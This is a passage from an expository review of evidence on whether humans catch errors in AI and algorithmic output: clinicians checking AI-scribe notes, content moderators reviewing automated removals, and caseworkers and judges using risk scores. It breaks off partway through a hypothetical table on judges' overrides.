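In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors without relying on the doctors who would sign the notes. They ran 142 recorded or written consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models compared the notes with the transcripts and listed possible errors, which a panel of models then tried to refute. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented patient identities and dates, which access to a patient's record might have prevented.

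The 31.3% is close to the 32% of drafts in which the Davis physicians reported a problem, but this may be a coincidence. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of their notes again, they found errors in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard used. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 panel-confirmed errors they examined, but in the same sessions they also judged all 13 of the possible errors the panel had rejected to be genuine. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone points out a possible error.

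Detection rates depend on the same choice of what counts as an error. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose but leaves a vague symptom description has caught every error under a strict definition and half of them under a looser one. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians flagged them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the software may have flagged many that were acceptable.

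### What edits and complaints reveal

The Davis physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. The median share of words changed was 9%, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The software company recorded the edits, and its records cover only part of the pilot.

Like acceptance rates, the share of notes left unedited doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. The physicians gave 68% of the drafts full marks, so a perfect reviewer who changed only faulty notes could have left about two-thirds untouched. If the two samples are comparable, the physicians edited at least half of all notes without finding a fault they would have reported. They may have been adding detail or adapting the text to their own style.

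Most edits do concern medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to 200 notes at another University of California hospital. Tests and procedures were involved in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% concerned style, such as politeness or how certain a statement sounded.

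But some medical edits add detail rather than correct errors. One example fixes an obvious mistake by changing a drug dose from "one pump" to 500 mg, while another makes a true statement more precise by changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings, so they could not identify errors that remained in the final notes. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

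Complaints are even less informative about how common errors are. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors at a large American hospital system could submit about each note. Across 50,123 visits, they commented on 0.93% of notes. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, and one left 151. The Davis physicians, who had to assess particular drafts, reported problems about 34 times as often. Different software could explain some of this gap, but most of it is probably because doctors corrected errors without reporting them or didn't notice them. The comments still help show what kinds of error occur. The largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5%, concerned medication.

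### Time saved and time spent checking

Careful editing uses up some of the time a scribe saves. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half over a day of 20 visits. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) also found that editing and proofreading sometimes cancelled out the time saved. Clinicians who adopt a scribe to finish work earlier have a reason to skim its notes, and the time-pressure experiments described above suggest that haste can make bad advice harder to reject.

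Harvey and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that clinicians needed to change less than a quarter of the text in 84% of AI-drafted notes. The clinicians judged the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note, but they based this judgement on audits of their own notes.

Randomised trials have so far provided more evidence about workload than about errors. Fox and colleagues describe a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two AI scribes with usual care and included 48,349 visits with a scribe. Physicians reported errors in surveys, and the researchers did not audit the notes. In what appears to be the same trial, O'Kane and colleagues report that time spent on notes changed modestly and that only one of the scribes did better than usual care. Random assignment makes the comparison of working time fair, but the surveys can't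 include errors that the physicians overlooked.

### From 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues also report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), in which professional transcriptionists did most of the correcting. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that clinicians catch most errors.

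The study covered 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including through billing or legal problems.

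| Version | Notes with a significant error (of 217) | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes with at least one significant error, not shares of errors. The number of such notes fell by a net 121, with transcriptionists accounting for 106 and physicians for 15. Hospitals that use AI scribes usually send the draft to the clinician without a transcriptionist's review, so the full drop to 7.8% is a poor guide to how safe their signed notes are.

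The physicians themselves reduced the number of significant errors from 41 to 21, a fall of 49%. If each error were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 34% to 64%. The 49% figure is close to a detection rate, but it is a net change, so any errors the physicians introduced would offset some of those they caught. The 41 errors were probably also harder to find than average, because a professional had already missed them. Physicians might catch a larger share of the errors in an uncorrected draft, although they would have far more to find.

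Sixteen of the signed notes still contained marks where the transcriptionist could not understand a word. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant. The marks were hard to miss, so some physicians may have signed without reading the note, while others may have forgotten what they had said.

### Missing facts and false statements

A clinician can find a false statement by reading the note and asking whether each sentence is true, but this doesn't reveal omissions. To notice that a note lacks an allergy, the clinician has to remember that the patient mentioned one, decide that it belongs in the note and then look for it. O'Kane and colleagues say omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician has to recognise that something is absent.

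AI reviewers also have trouble catching omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI models a transcript and tested whether they scored a flawed note lower than an otherwise identical clean one. Across eight designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% when the flaw was an addition or alteration but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the models first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which turns a search for something missing into a series of ordinary checks. This procedure might help clinicians too, but the study tested only models.

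Evidence on clinicians themselves is weaker. In the message simulation, most physicians missed the misspelled drug name as well as the failure to warn about urgent symptoms, so physicians can also miss errors that are visible in the text. The four drafts differed in too many ways to show which kind of error is harder to catch.

In audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes, while *One note in three* reports 23.1%. The percentage of notes with omissions varies much less. It was 15.4% in *One note in three* and 18% among the notes the Davis physicians assessed.

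Hallucinations are rarer than omissions, but a larger share of them are serious. The Davis physicians rated 9 of 41 hallucinations as a serious risk, compared with 7 of 64 omissions. O'Kane and colleagues report a similar pattern from research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were hallucinated, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the note wrongly left out. Doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could cause major harm. Multiplying these figures gives a rate of potentially major errors of about 0.6% for both note sentences and transcript sentences, though a transcript usually has more sentences than a note.

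An uncorrected omission doesn't necessarily make the record worse than it would have been without AI. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues describe, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented material. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes about the same visits. Doctors may therefore be right to concentrate on finding false statements, even if they overlook more omissions.

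### What the clinician remembers

Participants in most experiments know only what appears on the screen, while a doctor who signs a note took part in the conversation it describes. Two of the AI scribes in *One note in three* wrote physical examination findings for telephone consultations. Someone who read only the findings might think them reasonable, but the doctor would know that no examination took place. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, and the note recorded the splint as applied. Experiments with unfamiliar cases could greatly underestimate how often doctors catch such errors.

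Memory is less reliable for small details. One scribe recorded a paracetamol dose as one tablet instead of up to two. Another replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an allergy drug. Both notes look plausible, and a doctor who remembers the visit in general might not remember the exact words. Cardiologists in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describe catching more obvious errors, including advice to continue chemotherapy, which was outside their field, and a stomach drug that was replaced with the Dutch word for plant care. Because obvious errors are easier to catch, collections of errors that doctors caught contain many of them.

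Delay makes a physician's memory of the visit less useful for checking the note. The Davis physicians assessed half of their drafts more than 3.9 hours after the visit. In the dictation study, physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned the text. A doctor who signs notes at the end of the day may have seen a dozen other patients by then.

When clinicians answer a portal message, they can rely less on their memory of a visit, because the message often concerns something that happened afterwards. They work mainly from the patient's words and record, much as the physicians in the simulation did. The simulation's low detection rates are therefore more likely to hold for real messages than outsiders' success at finding errors in notes is to hold for the doctors who were at the visits.

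### The recording, the draft and the signed note

To measure whether clinicians catch errors in AI-written notes, researchers need to know what people said during the visit, what the AI drafted and what the clinician signed. Most studies lack at least one of these.

| Study | What people said | Draft | Signed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, dictated notes | Recordings | Yes | Yes |
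| Fox and colleagues, three scribes | Transcripts | Yes | No |
| Taylor and colleagues, Davis pilot | Physicians' memory | Yes | Amount of editing only |
| Guo and colleagues, edits to notes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the dictation study has all three, so its 49% reduction is the closest thing to a detection rate from real clinical documentation. The physicians in that study were checking their own dictation after a professional had corrected it. No study described here provides an equivalent figure for AI scribes, and the rate for them could be higher or lower than 49%. Errors in a scribe's fluent summary may be harder to see than misheard words, but scribes' uncorrected drafts may also contain more errors that are easy to spot.

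It is also unclear how often clinicians replace correct statements with wrong ones, whether they check less after months of good drafts, and how many of the errors they miss affect a patient's care. A hospital could answer some of these questions by having an independent clinician compare a random sample of recordings with the drafts and signed notes. But hospitals often have good reason to delete recordings, because doing so protects patients' privacy. O'Kane and colleagues favour automatic deletion where appropriate, but this destroys the best evidence of the scribe's errors. The hospital would therefore need patients' consent to keep the recordings until the comparison is finished.

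## What does content moderation show about human review of AI decisions?

No record can settle whether an online comment is hateful in the way a recording can settle what a patient told a doctor. Social media platforms and news sites use software to find posts that break their rules, and they employ moderators to decide about some of them. In a typical system, the software scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores and sends the rest to moderators, often with the riskiest first. The moderators decide quickly on one post after another, all day.

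On some platforms, most removals are automatic. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok's moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

### Why the queue is harder than a random sample

Suppose moderators judge 99% of clear-cut posts correctly but only 70% of ambiguous ones. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 900 of them clear-cut, they would be right about 96% of the time. If software handled those 900 and moderators reviewed the other 100, they would be right 70% of the time. An experiment with randomly chosen posts would therefore overestimate how accurate they are at work.

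*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides data on what such a queue would contain. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that about 0.29% were hateful. When the researchers ranked the tweets with the best available scoring software, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. These figures imply that about 4.5% of the tweets in that group were hateful, roughly 16 times the overall share.

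A moderator who starts at the top of the ranking sees hate much more often than someone reading tweets at random, which should reduce misses caused by hate being rare. But the non-hateful tweets near the top also look more like hate. In the top 0.5%, 38% were merely offensive: crude or aggressive, but not targeting a protected group. An experiment with the same share of violations as the queue would still be too easy if its harmless posts were obviously harmless.

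Moderators also can't catch posts they never see. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working through a ranked queue, using the staffing numbers Twitter had reported. This prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, because the moderators could not review enough of them.

### Two experiments with paid participants

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people do this. Its 450 online participants in Germany each looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose which provision of German criminal law an illegal post violated. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI. In both AI groups, the researchers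 made the advice right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

| Type of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Arguments for and against prevented many mistakes when the AI was wrong. The 4.7-point loss when it was right could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the better design depends on how often the AI errs. With e as the share of wrong advice, the gain from showing arguments on both sides is

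28e − 4.7(1 − e),

which is positive only if e is above about 14%. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the single suggestion would give slightly better average accuracy but let through about twice as many of the AI's errors.

The Top-N help in the study by Shi and colleagues also offered several candidates, but people given it did badly when the model was wrong. The results may differ from those of the newer experiment because Top-N gave only reasons in favour of each answer. Another possible reason is that many provisions in the newer experiment had only weak or placeholder arguments, which may have made it easier to narrow down the choice.

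The participants did the job of a user who reports a post rather than a moderator who decides what happens to it. They took a median of more than three minutes per decision. When the AI was right, they took about 30 seconds longer with arguments on both sides than with a single suggestion. A moderator with a long queue might not read the arguments at all.

Another approach is to have people decide in advance when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments. Most could search for a word and see how the model had classified comments containing it. The model would then act only on comments that it classified as toxic and that contained one of the chosen words. A randomly chosen comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules without a model.

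The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. The model was more precise with participants' rules than alone. On comments like those in its training data, the combination was also more precise than the ordinary keyword rules. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the ordinary rules were more precise. An experiment that tests a model only on familiar data could therefore favour a system that works worse than keyword rules in deployment. Precision also doesn't account for the toxic comments that the rules miss.

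Lai and colleagues mention that they once used a version of their model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. This anecdote suggests that false alarms matter more to people who have to deal with them every day than to participants who use a system for ten minutes, though it doesn't test the crowdworkers' rules.

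### Ten comments from a live system

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared decisions about real comments on the news site AOL. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied the data and surveyed its users. OpenWeb's AI system either published a comment and sent it to a moderator for checking, or held it until a moderator approved it. The study covers ten comments, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and the exposure of private information.

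The AI published seven of the ten comments, and moderators removed three of those. It held the other three, and moderators released one. So moderators overruled the AI on four of the ten. But OpenWeb and the researchers had picked the comments as typical examples of each kind of problem, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often moderators overrule the AI in general. The moderators also made their decisions after the AI did, so its choice may have influenced them.

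Later, 863 registered users judged the same comments without seeing either decision. They voted to leave the comments up 66% of the time, and agreed with the AI in 65% of their judgements and with the moderators in 54%. Users saw only the text, without the article or surrounding conversation, which could explain some of the disagreement. There were also only ten comments, so a different selection could have led users to agree more with the moderators than with the AI.

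There is very little evidence on how well moderators check AI decisions. Only one study described here compares a working AI system's decisions with professional moderators' decisions on the same posts. None of the studies measures over-reliance, meaning how often moderators accept a wrong AI decision that they would have rejected on their own.

### Repeated claims and working moderators

There is better evidence that one bias found in lab studies, the illusory truth effect, also affects professional moderators. People tend to rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before. Moderators see the same false claims repeatedly, so they might come to believe some of them and stop removing them.

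Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this effect on 199 moderators at TaskUs, a company that moderates content for technology firms. During their working day, the moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones, half of them false. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is only 3.2 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 7.1%.

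The effect had the same direction and about the same size in moderators as in the general public. Repetition raised accuracy ratings by 0.10 among the moderators, 0.11 in a sample of the Indian public and 0.10 in a sample of the Philippine public. In a second experiment with moderators, the estimate was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12), so moderators may be slightly less susceptible, but their job doesn't make them immune.

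The lab findings held for content moderators, but the study did not test moderation work itself. The moderators rated headlines rather than deciding what to remove, and no AI was involved. Asking how interesting a headline was may also have distracted them from whether it was true. In the second experiment, some moderators rated accuracy when they first saw the headlines, and repetition no longer made false headlines more believable to them. If moderators already think about accuracy while working, repetition could have a smaller effect in a real queue.

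Knowing that some claims are false may not be enough to stop repetition from making claims seem truer. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, this effect averaged 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned participants, before they first saw the claims, that some were false, and 0.44 when they didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance.

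### Error rates that platforms report

Some platforms estimate how often they remove posts by mistake. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people review samples of the content it has acted against on Facebook and Instagram, and calculates what share actually broke the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

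About one in eleven removals on Facebook was therefore wrong. But the figure combines removals by software and by people, so it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes people catch. It also leaves out posts that Meta should have removed but didn't.

Averages can also hide short periods with many errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongly flagged posts. Most experiments keep the AI's error rate constant, so they don't show whether reviewers would notice such a change.

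Reports under the Digital Services Act cover more platforms but are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate (after rounding) but caught only 52% of violations. Both figures can be true if violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, missing half the violations lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. YouTube reported catching 0.15% of violations in users' content and 99.96% in advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures probably measure different things.

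The public data don't reliably show whether a person took part in a decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X recorded them on the same day that users posted the content. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to compare decisions that people reviewed with those that software made alone.

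### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users in the EU can appeal moderation decisions, first to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. For the second half of 2025, *DSA appeals do they work* reports that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided.

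These percentages don't mean that 30% or 39% of all moderation decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 9% of them by mistake. Users appeal 15% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. The second reviewer reverses 80% of the appealed wrong removals and 10% of the appealed correct ones.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 90,000 | 910,000 | 1,000,000 |
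| Appealed | 13,500 | 18,200 | 31,700 |
| Reversed | 10,800 | 1,820 | 12,620 |

The reversal rate is 12,620 / 31,700, or about 40%, although only 9% of all removals were wrong. If users had appealed wrong and correct removals equally often, and the second reviewer had made no mistakes, a 40% reversal rate would mean that 40% of removals were wrong. The reversal rate alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a 9% error rate from a 40% one. In the example, users also never appealed 76,500 of the wrong removals, and 1,820 of the reversals were mistakes.

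Some reversals happen without anyone looking at the post. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, says it decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content in an eligible case. Eder, Russo and colleagues count more than 7,000 of these default decisions in their article *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. In about 3,000 other cases the centre could see the content, and it sided with the user in 59% of them. Users therefore won about 88% of all these cases, but most of those wins were defaults, which don't show whether the platform was right. The 59% covers only disputes that users cared enough about to pursue. Some of that article's authors work for another dispute body, which has an interest in showing that outside review is useful.

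### When people disagree about the right answer

All these calculations assume that each decision is either right or wrong, but in moderation the answer can depend on whom you ask. The results for the ten AOL comments differ greatly depending on whether the moderators or the majority of users decide which comments should come down.

| Who defines the right answer | Comments that should come down | Of these, held by the AI | Acceptable comments held by the AI |
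|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moderators | 5 | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Majority of users | 1 | 0 | 3 of 9 |

The moderators also did badly by the users' standard. They left up the one comment that most users wanted to remove, and removed five of the nine that most users would have kept. Often the users had noticed the same problem but didn't think it justified removal. In 35% of the users' decisions to leave a comment up, they gave a reason such as the comment being toxic, but not toxic enough to remove.

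A platform can avoid part of this problem by measuring whether moderators apply its own policy, regardless of what users think of that policy. According to the Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. But people also interpret the same policy differently. Meta's estimate of how much adult nudity and sexual activity appears on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

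Small labelling errors can make a perfect moderator appear to miss most violations. Suppose 40 of 1,000 queued posts break the rules, and the person whose labels are treated as correct mislabels 5% of the violations and 5% of the harmless posts. That person labels 38 of the real violations and 48 harmless posts as violations. A moderator who flags exactly the 40 real violations will match only 38 of those 86 labels, for an apparent detection rate of 44%.

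Having several people label each post reduces random errors but doesn't resolve disagreement about where to draw the line. Using only posts on which everyone agrees would make the detection rate easier to interpret but would leave out many of the difficult cases that software sends to moderators. Tonneau and colleagues found that their annotators agreed most about extreme hate speech. The detection rate is therefore most meaningful for posts such as explicit threats and least meaningful for borderline insults, where platforms most need human judgement.

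## Do officials follow wrong risk scores as experiments predict?

People can still read a comment that a moderator removed and debate whether it broke the rules, but nobody can find out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have committed a crime if released. When deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, many American judges use a risk score, a number that a statistical model calculates from someone's records to estimate how likely a bad outcome is, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Child-welfare agencies use similar scores, which estimate how much danger a child is in, to help call workers decide whether the agency should investigate a report of possible abuse.

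A risk score can be wrong because the software miscalculated it or because the model predicts badly. Researchers can prove a miscalculation by calculating the score again, but a bad prediction is hard to prove in any one case, because a defendant given a 30% risk may commit no crime even if the estimate was right.

### What crowdworkers do with a score

In a typical experiment, crowdworkers read a short description of a defendant and predict whether the defendant will offend again. Some of them also see a risk score. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports one such experiment. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. The review also describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which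 participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. If officials behave like these participants, a score should change few of their decisions and make them slightly more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. Lab studies of other tasks suggest that officials will also accept some wrong advice.

Lurie and Mulligan (2020) object in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* that crowdworkers lack judges' training, professional identity and place in an organisation. Judges also have aims that the score ignores. Lurie and Mulligan cite research by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges were consistently lenient towards defendants aged 23 or younger, even though youth strongly predicts another arrest. An experiment that rewards only accurate prediction would count this leniency as a mistake.

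Recruiting judges for the experiments would not fully solve the problem. In a 1975 study that Lurie and Mulligan also cite, factors such as a prior criminal record influenced judges when they read short written cases. In court, the same judges almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation on bail. The study involved no algorithm, but it suggests that judges can decide differently in an experiment than in court.

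Experiments also give people unrealistically little information. Crowdworkers usually see the same few facts that the model uses, so they have little basis for knowing when it is wrong, while an official may know something about the case that the model doesn't. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that real judges also see a lot of irrelevant material, which could make their predictions worse.

### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

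*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when a deployed tool displayed wrong scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home by the authorities and to be reported again. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

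After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the flag. An ethics board would probably not let researchers plant such errors in real abuse cases, so such evidence is rare.

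Among cases with the same displayed score, workers investigated those with right scores and those with wrong scores at different rates, so they were not following the screen blindly.

| Cases | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All cases with a flag on the screen | 66% |
| Cases with a flag on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
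| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Whatever score the screen showed, workers investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions about cases with understated scores were often justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency provided services to the family in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

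Workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They knew the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped but could not test whether it did. Workers hired after the launch might have less practice at reading the records themselves.

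These comparisons show that workers used other information, but they don't rule out harm from the wrong scores. Cases with understated scores were riskier than other cases with the same displayed score, so workers had good reason to treat them differently. Measuring the harm requires comparing cases with equal real risk but different displayed scores. In a later reanalysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova came closer by comparing cases with the same correct score and adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

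When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. If workers had followed the understated scores, the odds would have been lower. But the errors did not affect families at random. Investigated families with understated scores were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened, so they were probably at greater risk than their correct scores suggested. Workers might have investigated still more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

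In the reanalysis, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high after a mistaken flag as in similar cases without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The need for a supervisor's approval may therefore have led workers to investigate some families unnecessarily. This doesn't contradict the first study, because workers may correct only part of the error. An investigation would then be more likely after a mistaken flag than if there were no flag, but less likely than after a correct one.

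Both results about mistaken flags are uncertain because the reanalysis found only 41 such cases. The observed rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% rate for all flagged cases. The evidence that workers resisted scores that were too low is much stronger.

### What caseworkers make of a score

County records show what workers decided but not how they used the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of caseworkers discussing reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The usable recordings cover 41 meetings and 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score, also from 1 to 20, and told those teams to look at it only after their initial discussion.

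The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They never questioned a score that matched their view. When a score didn't match, they usually explained why the tool was wrong and kept their decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to take no further action before it saw a score of 16 or 20. Across the reports, scores had no detectable relation to decisions.

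Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. But they also assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. People who dismiss every score they disagree with avoid being misled, but they also learn nothing when a score is correct. We can't tell from the recordings which scores were correct.

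In Allegheny County, scores did affect decisions. Before the tool launched, workers investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a flag; afterwards, they investigated 71%. One possible reason for the difference from Douglas is that Allegheny workers needed approval to overrule a flag, while Douglas caseworkers had reached a view before they saw the score. The Douglas tool was also new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

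Evidence from courts supports the idea that officials follow advice more when rejecting it could have worse consequences for them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for a decision, perhaps because a release that follows official advice is easier to defend.

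Elections can also change how judges respond. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual behavior. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made the judges more willing to detain people but no better at choosing whom to detain. Few experiments with crowdworkers include this kind of pressure.

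### The trial in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of cases to find out whether scores improve decisions. The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

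They counted two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who was then arrested again, and cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again after a signature bond. Only the first kind is visible, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose that each half of the trial had 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

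| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 550 | 540 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Since chance decided which cases came with a PSA, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond. If 10 fewer of them received one, 10 more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. Mistaken releases fell by 10 and unnecessary cash bail rose by 10, so the total number of mistakes stayed the same. In general,

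change in mistakes = change in (signature bond, arrested again) − change in (signature bond, not arrested again).

Researchers can observe both terms on the right, so they can measure the change in mistakes without knowing the total.

In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but neither kind of mistake became significantly more or less common. The crowdworker experiments therefore correctly predicted that the score would have only a small influence, though the trial did not confirm the gain in accuracy.

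The experiments were also a poor guide to how the judge would compare with the algorithm. Following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, and so would following Llama 3, a language model given the same information. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The data favour the judge over the PSA if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest, and are inconclusive below that ratio.

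### Overriding the right cases

The Dane County judge went against the PSA's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. This rate shows that the judge was willing to disagree with the algorithm, but not whether the judge did so in the right cases. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that reversing a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. Two of these three hypothetical judges override the same number of recommendations.

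| Judge | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Mistakes in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
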